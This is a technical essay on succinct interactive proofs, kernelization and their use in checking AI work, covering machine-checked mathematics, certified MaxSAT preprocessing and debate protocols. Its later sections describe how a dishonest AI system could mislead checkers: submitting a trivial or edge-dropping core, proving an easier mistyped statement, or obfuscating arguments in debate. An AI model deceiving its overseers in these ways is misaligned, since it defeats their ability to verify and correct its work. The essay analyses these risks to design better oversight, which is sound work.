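If each clause has $d\ge3$ literals, a PCP of length polynomial in $n$ exists, because there are only $O(n^d)$ different clauses. The sampling argument uses a PCP of length $\ell$ to compress the formula to $O(\ell\log n)$ bits, so by Dell and van Melkebeek's bound, $\ell$ can't be $O(n^{d-\varepsilon})$ for any $\varepsilon>0$ under the standard assumption. Oded Goldreich notes in *Oded's comments* that the known PCPs for such formulas were longer than the smaller of $n^d$ and the number of clauses. He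 had thought this was an artefact of how their constructions begin, but the theorem shows that in the worst case no PCP can be much shorter than $n^d$.

Bronfman and Rothblum avoid the impossibility result by relaxing PCPs as they relaxed compression, so that convincing proofs of false statements may exist as long as no efficient prover can find one. For satisfiability and many other NP problems, they construct proofs whose length is polynomial in the certificate's length, apart from factors for security and the logarithm of the instance length. The verifier first processes the entire instance and keeps a short cryptographic hash of it, then reads a constant number of bits of the proof.

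This construction needs a public random string and the cryptographic assumption that solving linear equations with small random errors is hard even for sub-exponential-time algorithms. It also doesn't help with claims that every formula in a large set is satisfiable, because the certificate contains an assignment for each formula and so grows with the number of formulas.

### A short string and a short conversation

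Kalai and Raz showed in *Interactive PCP* (2007) that a succinct string is enough if the verifier can also question the prover. The prover first writes a string of length polynomial in the number of variables $n$. The verifier then exchanges messages with the prover and reads a single bit of the string. For a formula in clause form of length $m$, the messages total only $(\log m)^{O(1)}$ bits. The result needs no unproven assumption and holds against provers with unlimited computing power. The verifier accepts a correct proof with probability close to 1 and a false one with probability only slightly above ½, and repetition can reduce the probability of accepting a false proof.

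The string encodes the satisfying assignment as the values of a polynomial, and it doesn't depend on the formula. To test many clauses at once, the verifier can select each clause with a coin toss and check whether the assignment violates an odd number of the selected clauses. This number is always zero if the assignment violates no clause, and odd with probability exactly ½ if it violates at least one, because changing the coin toss for any violated clause changes the parity. The test therefore catches a single violation among a million clauses half the time.

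Sending the prover a million coin tosses would make the conversation too long, so Kalai and Raz use an error-correcting code to expand a short random string into a selection of clauses. If every clause has three literals, the parity is the value of a degree-3 polynomial in the assignment. The conversation reduces the claim that this value is zero to a claim about the value of a related polynomial at one random point. The prover supplies the part of that second value that depends on the assignment, and the verifier uses the string to check it. The verifier computes the other part from the formula, which takes time polynomial in $m$ because every selected clause contributes.

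The string doesn't depend on the formula, so the prover can commit to the string before knowing what it will have to prove. Kalai and Raz suggest a chess contest between programs written as formulas. Each player would commit to a formula before the contest and later prove, without revealing the formula, that it chose every move. This would prevent players from secretly using a team of grandmasters.

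### An interactive proof that the answer is no

Kalai and Raz's string encodes a certificate, so their method proves only yes answers. Chakraborty and Santhanam, in *Instance Compression for the Polynomial Hierarchy and Beyond*, give succinct interactive proofs for quantified formulas, which may alternate "for every" and "there is" any number of times. Unsatisfiability has this form, because for every assignment there is a clause that it violates. The total length of the messages is polynomial in the number of variables, and the result needs no unproven assumption, but the prover needs unlimited computing power.

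Their protocol adapts a famous interactive proof from the early 1990s. To apply it to unsatisfiability, we number the clauses in binary, write $j$ for the digits of a clause's number, and define a polynomial

$$V(x,j)=\sum_i\,[j=i]\cdot v_i(x).$$

Here $v_i(x)$ is 1 if the assignment $x$ violates clause $i$ and 0 otherwise. We write it as a product with a factor $1-x_a$ for each literal "$x_a$" and a factor $x_a$ for each literal "not $x_a$". The term $[j=i]$ is also a product, equal to 1 if $j$ encodes the number $i$ and 0 if it encodes any other number. We calculate modulo a prime $p$ and allow the variables to take values other than 0 and 1.

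Three operations turn $V$ into the truth value of the whole statement:

- "for every $y$" replaces $f(y)$ with $f(0)\cdot f(1)$;
- "there is a $y$" replaces $f(y)$ with $1-(1-f(0))(1-f(1))$;
- linearisation replaces $f(y)$ with $(1-y)f(0)+yf(1)$, which has the same values at 0 and 1 but degree at most 1.

Each quantifier can double the degree in the remaining variables, so we linearise those variables after each quantifier. The result is 1 if the formula is unsatisfiable and 0 otherwise. Computing it directly can take exponential time, so the verifier undoes the operations one at a time with the prover's help, starting with the last.

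Consider the formula "$x$ and not $x$", where clause 0 is "$x$" and clause 1 is "not $x$". Then $V(x,j)=(1-j)(1-x)+jx$. With $p=101$, the proof of unsatisfiability could go as follows.

1. The prover sends the linearised polynomial in $x$, which is the constant 1. The verifier checks that $1\cdot1=1$ and picks a random value, $x=5$.
2. The prover sends the polynomial before linearisation, $1-x+x^2$. The verifier checks that $(1-5)\cdot1+5\cdot1=1$ and picks a new random value, $x=7$, where the polynomial has the value 43.
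3. The prover sends $V(7,j)=13j-6$. Its values at 0 and 1 are −6 and 7, so the verifier checks that $1-(1+6)(1-7)=43$. It then picks $j=2$, where the polynomial has the value 20.
4. The verifier computes $V(7,2)=(-1)(-6)+2\cdot7=20$ from the formula itself and accepts.

Now suppose the formula is "$x$ and $x$", which $x=1$ satisfies. The correct polynomial in the first step is $1-x$, but this fails the check, so a dishonest prover must send a different one. Two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree at no more than two points, so the prover's claim is still false at the verifier's random point, except with probability at most $2/p$. The same holds in each later step, until the verifier computes the last value itself and discovers the error.

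Let $N$ be the number of quantified variables, counting both the formula's variables and the binary digits of the clause numbers. The proof takes $N(N+1)/2$ steps. For 100 variables and a million clauses, $N=100+20=120$, so the proof takes 7,260 steps. With a 64-bit prime, each step takes at most 256 bits, so the whole proof takes less than two million bits, and a dishonest prover succeeds with probability below $10^{-15}$. A billion clauses would increase the number of steps only to 8,515.

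Chakraborty and Santhanam claim that every message has degree at most 2, but they don't number the clauses in their own description. Numbering or some similar device is necessary, because a variable that occurs in 1,000 clauses could otherwise lead to a message of degree 1,000.

The same method can prove a no answer for the Vertex Cover kernel with $k=20$. The claim is that for every list of 20 vertices, there is an edge that the list doesn't touch. Each vertex and each edge can be written as a 9-bit number, so $N=189$ and the proof takes 17,955 steps. For $k=40$, it takes 101,926 steps, while the simple search tree can have a trillion leaves. (The best search trees may be smaller than this proof for such values of $k$, but they grow exponentially.)

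In the last step, the verifier has to read the full instance once, which means at most 400 edges for the kernel but a million clauses for the large formula. The final point depends only on the verifier's random numbers, so a trusted program could choose them and compute the value at that point in advance. A limited checker could then carry out the conversation without reading the formula, provided the prover didn't learn the numbers early.

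It is unclear whether a similar proof exists for circuits. A circuit can reuse intermediate results, so the degree of its polynomial can grow exponentially with the circuit's size. The prime would then have to be so large that a single number could take as many bits as the circuit itself.

### Proofs about as long as the certificate

In an interactive oracle proof, the prover sends a new string in every round. The verifier answers each with a random challenge and, at the end, reads only a few bits of the strings. ZKProof's *Information Theoretic Proof Systems Part II* (2020) credits this model to Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner and, independently, to Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum. Kalai and Raz's interactive PCPs are a special case.

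Nassar and Rothblum report in *Succinct Interactive Oracle Proofs* that Ron-Zewi and Rothblum brought the total length of the messages close to that of the certificate. Their result covers satisfiability and every other NP problem whose certificates a polynomial-time algorithm can check with little memory. It needs no unproven assumption, but the verifier still runs in time polynomial in the length of the full instance.

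Nassar and Rothblum turn these proofs into zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the verifier without revealing the certificate. For a certificate of $n$ bits and an instance of length $m$, the messages have a total length of

$$(1+\gamma)\,n+m^\beta\cdot\mathrm{poly}(\lambda)$$

bits, where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ can be arbitrarily small positive constants and $\lambda$ sets the level of security. This version assumes that one-way functions exist.

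Nassar and Rothblum also give evidence that circuits are harder. Suppose circuit satisfiability had a succinct interactive oracle proof with a constant number of rounds, in which the verifier reads $O(\log m)$ bits. A randomized polynomial-time algorithm could then preprocess any circuit so that deciding whether it is satisfiable takes memory polynomial in the number of inputs, however many gates the circuit has. They conjecture that such preprocessing is impossible. Enumerating the inputs takes little memory, but evaluating the circuit on each one seems to require storing the results of its gates.

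### Why the compression limits do not apply

In Dell and van Melkebeek's game, Alice has to send Bob many bits because he doesn't know the formula. In an interactive proof, the prover already has the formula, so the verifier needs to send only random challenges. Interactive proofs are also designed for provers who may lie, whereas Bob is honest.

The sampling argument against succinct PCPs requires the prover to fix the whole proof before the verifier chooses a test. In an interactive proof, the prover's messages can depend on earlier challenges, so a compressed instance would have to include the verifier's final test for every possible sequence of challenges. Nassar and Rothblum show that a polynomial number of sampled challenges per round is enough. But with 1,000 possible challenges in each round, three rounds give a billion sequences, and 7,260 rounds give $10^{21{,}780}$.

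If the number of rounds is constant and the verifier reads only a constant number of bits, the list of tests has polynomial length. Sampling then gives a compression again, so under the standard assumption, satisfiability has no succinct interactive oracle proof of this kind. Kalai and Raz's protocol avoids this limit because its number of rounds grows with the size of the formula.

Interactive proofs of unsatisfiability are also consistent with the standard assumption that unsatisfiable formulas have no short certificates in general. A transcript of the conversation is not a certificate, because a prover who knows the challenges in advance can cheat. For the satisfiable formula "$x$ and $x$", a prover who knows that the verifier will pick $x=5$ can send a polynomial of degree 2 that equals 1 at 0 and 1, as the check requires, and has the correct value, −4, at 5. All its later claims are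 then true, and the verifier accepts. Drucker's proof could turn an interactive proof into a certificate by fixing the random bits in the advice, but that interactive proof had only a constant number of messages. A similar conversion for a protocol with thousands of rounds would give short certificates of unsatisfiability and contradict the assumption.

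## Whether a human or a model can check AI work by inspecting a small core

Reading one small object and deciding whether it is right would be much simpler for a checker than an interactive proof, which can take thousands of rounds. Suppose an AI system has searched a database of a million records for contradictions and claims that deleting 40 records removes them all, or that 40 are not enough. Nobody wants to go through a million records to check this, but a person could study a graph with a few hundred edges.

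The theorems about kernels concern graphs and formulas, so applying them to the oversight of AI is an inference. For a small core to be a useful check on AI work, four conditions have to hold:

- the question has a formal statement;
- its parameter is small;
- the checker can trust the reduction from the original to the core;
- the checker can decide the core.

A reduction can preserve an answer only if the question is stated formally. Whether a contract protects a client's interests has no formally defined answer, although whether it uses its terms consistently may have one. Even a formal question can have a large parameter, and the core may then be large too. If 200,000 of the million records must be removed, the Nemhauser–Trotter rule may leave 400,000 vertices. A small core can also be too hard to solve. Graph 016 from the PACE contest has only 153 vertices, but five programs failed to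 solve it in half an hour.

The need to trust the reduction is easy to overlook, because a faulty reduction leaves no trace in the core.

### Why a small core can be worthless

A kernelization algorithm runs in polynomial time, so it usually can't solve the problem and has to leave the difficulty in the kernel. An AI system that produces a core may not be limited to polynomial time. If it can solve the original problem, it can output a graph without edges when the answer is yes, and a single edge with a budget of zero when the answer is no. Both outputs are small, equivalent to the original and very easy to decide.

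But a mistaken or dishonest system can output the same edgeless graph when the answer is no, so inspecting the graph gives the checker no evidence about whether the claim is true.

A core that looks like real work can be just as misleading. Suppose a correct reduction would have produced 41 disjoint edges with a budget of 40, which is a no-instance. If the system loses one edge, the remaining 40 form a yes-instance, and a checker that sees only the core can't tell that an edge is missing. The missing edge is still in the original graph, but if that graph has a million edges, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of including it.

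The evidence therefore has to come from a proof that the core is equivalent to the original, and such a proof can't always be short unless NP equals coNP. Suppose that any two equivalent instances of Vertex Cover had a short certificate of their equivalence. We could then prove that a graph has no cover of size $k$ by certifying that it is equivalent to a single edge with a budget of zero, which is a no-instance. Every no-instance would have a short certificate, so NP would equal coNP. If the system may choose any core, proving that the core is equivalent can be as hard as proving the original claim.

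This difficulty disappears if a fixed polynomial-time procedure produces the core, because anyone who has the original can rerun it and compare the results. A limited checker can't do this by hand, but an ordinary computer can apply Buss's rules to a million edges in seconds. The checker then has to trust the program instead of the AI system, but the program is short, and people can examine it once and use it for every instance.

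Some reductions also come with evidence that is easier to check than to find. For a crown decomposition, the AI system can supply the crown, the head and the matching. A simple program can then confirm in one pass over the graph that these form a crown decomposition, regardless of how the system found them.

A core is mainly useful for checking the claim that 40 deletions are not enough. If the claim is that 40 are enough, a program can test the list of 40 records directly on the original database.

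### Mathematics that a program checks

In machine-checked mathematics, a person reads a short statement and a small trusted program checks its long proof. The statement, the definitions and the proof are written in a formal language such as Lean, and the program tests each step of the proof against fixed rules of logic. This program is called the proof assistant's kernel and is unrelated to the kernels of parameterized complexity.

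On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. They came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. About 42 percent of the main results had a formal version. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

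If a result has no formal version, somebody has to follow the whole argument. In February, when its models attempted ten research problems, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is difficult to establish for such problems without expert review.

A person checking a formalized result can read only the statement and the definitions it uses, and leave the proof to a program. This saves a lot of reading, but it isn't kernelization, because the statement is the original question and the proof is a certificate for it. The limits on compression don't apply, since the program reads the entire proof. That proof may be extremely long, because in any consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic, no computable function of a statement's length bounds the length of its shortest proof.

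The person still has to decide whether the formal statement expresses the intended question, and mistakes happen. A thread in the Lean Zulip chat archive discusses an algebra exercise that OpenAI had published with a machine-found proof. Bolton Bailey, a reader, noticed that one assumption described the function $f$ where it should have described $g$. A member of the team agreed that the typo made the problem much easier, but said the proof was still valid for the statement as written. Student contractors had written the formal statements and had made such errors before.

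A typo like this can make a statement worthless. Suppose a theorem assumes that $f(x)=ax+b$ for all $x$, with $a\ne b$, and a second assumption, meant to be $g(x)=bx+a$, is mistyped as $f(x)=bx+a$. Setting $x=0$ gives $b=a$, which contradicts $a\ne b$, so any conclusion follows from the assumptions. Lean would correctly accept a proof of the theorem. Asking for one example that satisfies all the assumptions would expose the mistake, because none exists.

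OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, presents ten results that each solve a long-standing open problem or make substantial progress on one. According to noze's company blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the results fill 249 pages and each has a Lean proof, so reading only the ten statements is much less work. The risk of a wrong statement is greater when an AI system writes both the statement and the proof, because it can then prove something easier than it claims, just as it can supply a trivial core.

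A short statement can also be hard to read correctly. One of the claimed results from October is the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a special family of geometric objects. It takes one line to state in English, but a formal version depends on definitions of varieties, cohomology classes and algebraic cycles, and an error in any of these could change what the formal statement means.

A correct statement with a valid proof may still not be new, and Lean doesn't test for novelty. Scientific American reports that the key step in a recent result by OpenAI's model Astra combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

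### Preprocessing with a proof log

A preprocessing program can produce a machine-checkable proof that its output is equivalent to its input. The most developed example is for maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT). A MaxSAT instance has hard clauses, which every solution must satisfy, and soft clauses, each with a penalty for violating it. The task is to minimize the total penalty. *Certified MaxSAT Preprocessing* (Ihalainen, Oertel and colleagues, 2024) extends a preprocessor called MaxPre so that it logs a proof that the reduced instance has the same optimal value as the original.

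The log consists of linear inequalities between variables that are 0 or 1, so the clause "$x$ or $y$" becomes $x+y\ge1$. Every entry adds an inequality, deletes one or changes the penalty function. In an example from the paper, two soft clauses become

$$x_3+(1-x_4)+b_1\ge1,\qquad x_4+(1-x_5)+b_2\ge1.$$

Setting $b_1$ or $b_2$ to 1 allows the corresponding clause to go unsatisfied, with a penalty of 2 or 3. MaxPre simplifies the pair as follows.

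1. It adds the two inequalities. Since $x_4$ and $1-x_4$ add up to 1, this gives $x_3+(1-x_5)+b_1+b_2\ge1$, which no longer contains $x_4$.
2. It deletes the two original inequalities. For each deletion, the log specifies how to repair an assignment that satisfies everything else but violates the deleted inequality. The repair is to set $x_4$ to 0 for the first and to 1 for the second.
3. It sets $b_2$ to 0, because $b_1$ now serves the same purpose at a lower cost.

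One inequality remains, $x_3+(1-x_5)+b_1\ge1$.

Deletions need justification because dropping a constraint can create solutions that the original instance does not allow. MaxPre can therefore reduce an instance to nothing only if it can justify every deletion. By contrast, DRAT, the standard proof format for SAT solvers, generally shows only that the output is satisfiable if the input is. An empty formula is always satisfiable, so such a proof doesn't rule out that the input was replaced with a trivial yes-instance.

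A program called VeriPB checks the log and breaks it into elementary steps, which a second program, CakePB, checks again. The proof assistant HOL4 has verified CakePB down to its machine code. According to Ihalainen and colleagues, a person only has to inspect the formal definition of MaxSAT to trust CakePB's result. This definition is short and is the same for instances of any size.

They tested the method on 1,130 instances from a 2023 competition. MaxPre finished 1,081 within the time and memory limits without logging, and 1,073 with it. Logging increased the running time by 46 percent on average (geometric mean). Checking took 113 times as long as the preprocessing, so ten seconds of preprocessing would take about 19 minutes to check. CakePB confirmed 991 of the 1,073 results, and checking ran out of time or memory on the other 82.

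A solver can also log its search for the best solution. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving* (2025) reports that logging had a median overhead of 19 percent for one such solver, but on a tenth of the instances the solver took more than 4.61 times as long. With both logs, programs can check everything from the original instance to the final answer, so nobody has to inspect the core.

The log need not come from a trusted program. VeriPB and CakePB would check a reduced instance and log written by an AI system in the same way. But they would confirm only that the reduced instance is equivalent to the original, not that it is small.

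### Debate over a long argument

No program can check whether a legal contract is well drafted, because that depends on human judgement. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for such tasks. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge picks the winner. The debate is meant to narrow the judge's attention from a long piece of work to one small claim.

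*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes the work as a computation of $T$ steps, some of which need human judgement. In one protocol, one system (the writer) sets out every step, another (the critic) points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the final result is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest critic will point to such a step. The critic loses if every step is right.

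The number of human judgements is therefore constant, however long the argument is. The theorem assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. It also applies only to work that a person with enough time could check by reading the full record.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues count the bits the judge has to read in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026). If a circuit with $s$ gates can do the computation, the judge needs at most $\log_2 s+3$ bits, which give the number of the gate the critic points to, the writer's value for that gate, and the values of its two inputs. This is 23 bits for a million gates and 33 for a billion. If the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the input, the judge must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits, because a procedure that reads only $\ell$ bits can depend on at most $2^\ell$ positions in total.

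These numbers don't contradict the limits on compression, because the step that the judge checks is not equivalent to the original task. If a record of a million steps contains one error, checking any of the other 999,999 would make the writer look right. The judge can draw a conclusion from one step only because the critic has seen the whole record and has a reason to choose the weakest step. A compressed instance would have to determine the answer without the critic, so it would need to cover every step the critic might choose.

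In a debate, the judge has to trust the critic rather than a reduction. If the critic can't find the error, or gains from hiding it, the judge sees a correct step and accepts a wrong result.

People also disagree, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove a second theorem in which each judgement is random. At each step the writer predicts the probability of a particular judgement, for example that three quarters of reviewers would find a methodological flaw in a given study. If the critic objects, the judge's side tests the prediction by asking many people.

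The number of judgements now grows with $K^2$, where $K$ measures how sensitive the result is. If the probability of each individual judgement changes by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final result changes by at most $K\delta$. For $K=1$, the printed protocol uses $192\cdot150^2\cdot\ln100$ samples, or about 20 million judgements for one disputed step. This number doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it is hardly practical. (A version that the paper's authors verified in Lean has different constants.)

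### When neither debater can find the error

A dishonest writer can divide an easy question into parts so that one part is wrong but neither debater can tell which. Suppose it claims that the product of two huge primes is itself prime. The critic can use a fast test to find that this is false. The writer then splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. One of these claims must be wrong, but finding out which means factoring the number, which may be infeasible for both debaters. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that arguments of this kind had arisen on their own in debate experiments.

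In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the critic, now called the estimator, gives a probability for each part instead of having to find the error. The writer, now called the prover, then picks a part whose probability it judges too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part. In the example, the estimator can give each range a 10 percent chance of containing a factor. A prover that can't locate the factors can't reliably pick a range where this estimate is far off, so it gains very little.

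A human judge is needed only in the last round, but one debate gives little evidence about who is right. With $d$ rounds and $q$ parts per round, it takes about $\rho^d$ debates to get a useful training signal, compared with $q^d$ if the critic picks parts at random. Here $\rho$ measures the stability of the argument. If each part is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion drawn from the parts is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. For example, if two thirds of many studies find that a drug works, the claim that most of the studies find this has $\rho=4$. With $q=10$, $d=5$ and $\rho=4$, a useful signal takes about 1,000 debates instead of 100,000.

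An honest prover needs a stable argument to be sure of winning. Against a dishonest prover, the estimator can avoid losing on average even if the argument is unstable, so the protocol may reject correct work but doesn't reward false claims. The estimator may need much more computation than the prover, since the bound contains a factor of $q\,2^{3q}$, or about ten billion for $q=10$. The guarantee applies to what systems learn from many debates, so the judge can still be wrong in individual debates. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which defined stability incorrectly.

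These results help least with work that is correct only if every part is correct. If a conclusion requires all ten parts to be right, then $\rho=10$, and the protocol needs as many debates as picking parts at random. If a result requires $T$ uncertain judgements all to be favourable, $K$ can be close to $T$, and the protocol for random judgements then takes more work than asking about every step.

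In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate requires two systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. They use a single prover, as in the interactive proofs for formulas. Those proofs turn the computation into a polynomial, which is impossible for human judgement because nobody has code for it. Chen and colleagues instead require the computation to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the judgements change.

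The verifier can then rely on spot checks. If more than 1 percent of a million judgements are wrong, a random sample of 460 has about a 99 percent chance of including a wrong one. The actual protocols are more complicated because a question put to a person may depend on earlier judgements, but the number of human judgements still grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, apart from smaller factors. This approach fails if one wrong judgement can change the result. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-prover system can cover every computation that relies on outside judgements.

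### People and models as checkers

A kernel bound limits the size of the core, but how reliably a person or a model can decide a core of that size has to be tested.

In *Human Performance on Hard Non-Euclidean Graph Problems*, Carruthers, Masson and Stege (2012) asked people to find small vertex covers, which they called a preliminary step. People did equally well whether or not the graph could be drawn without crossing edges. Earlier studies had found that people quickly get close to the best solution to the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of points. But getting close isn't enough to decide a core. If the budget is 40 vertices, a person who finds a cover of 41 still doesn't know whether a cover of 40 exists.

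Carruthers, Stege and Masson later gave people versions of Vertex Cover and Independent Set that differed only in their description of the goal. In *The Role of the Goal in Solving Hard Computational Problems* (2018), they concluded that earlier studies may have underestimated how well people handle NP-hard problems. Tests of human checkers should therefore use the instructions the checkers will have in practice.

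To assess a language model as a checker, one can measure how often it answers correctly on cores of each size. These tests are easy to build because one can construct graphs with known answers. For instance, covering ten disjoint triangles and a separate edge takes 21 vertices, so any graph that contains them is a no-instance for $k=20$. A model might do well on such graphs and still fail on cores that another AI system has chosen to mislead it. A fixed reduction procedure gives that system less freedom to choose the core.

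Small error rates also add up. A checker that misjudges one edge in 200 makes two mistakes on average when it tests a proposed cover on 400 edges. Where a certificate exists, it is safer for the person or model to propose the answer and for a program to test it. If the checker can run software, a solver will often decide the core too, and the person mainly has to check that the formal question is the right one.

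### Warning or worst case

Suppose an AI system condenses any list of checks into one short report whose length depends on the longest check but not on the number of checks. If the checks can be as hard as satisfiability and the report always preserves whether all of them pass, the system performs an AND-distillation, which the lower bounds rule out under the standard assumption.

Training doesn't get around this limit. A trained network of polynomial size that runs for a polynomial number of steps is a polynomial-time algorithm with its weights as advice. The proofs that rule out distillations still work with advice, because the certificate checker can receive the same advice. Drucker's theorem also covers algorithms that use randomness and sometimes err. As the lists grow, any such system must therefore fail on some of them, write longer reports or take more than polynomial time.

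The other reading is that these worst-case results have little bearing on actual tasks. The parts of a real software project or database usually have much in common, unlike the unrelated instances that the proofs combine. Reduction rules also reduced some of the PACE graphs to nothing, although no theorem guaranteed this. The checker doesn't always need a single core either. It can inspect many small pieces separately, although the amount of reading then grows with the task.

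Unlike an arbitrary formula, AI work also has a history. If a system reached its conclusion with a proven method in a feasible number of steps, a program can check the record of those steps as a certificate, even if the answer is "no". The record doesn't prove the conclusion if the method only usually works.

Which reading applies depends largely on who chooses the instances. For a company's existing databases, running the reduction rules shows what remains. The worst case matters more when the AI system being checked also decides how to organise its work, because it may produce work that is hard to check, either deliberately or because training happened to reward it.

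The checker can respond by setting a limit on the core's size in advance. A trusted program applies fixed reduction rules to whatever the system submits, and the checker rejects any work whose core exceeds the limit. This will reject some correct work, but it gives the system a reason to produce work that the checker can verify.
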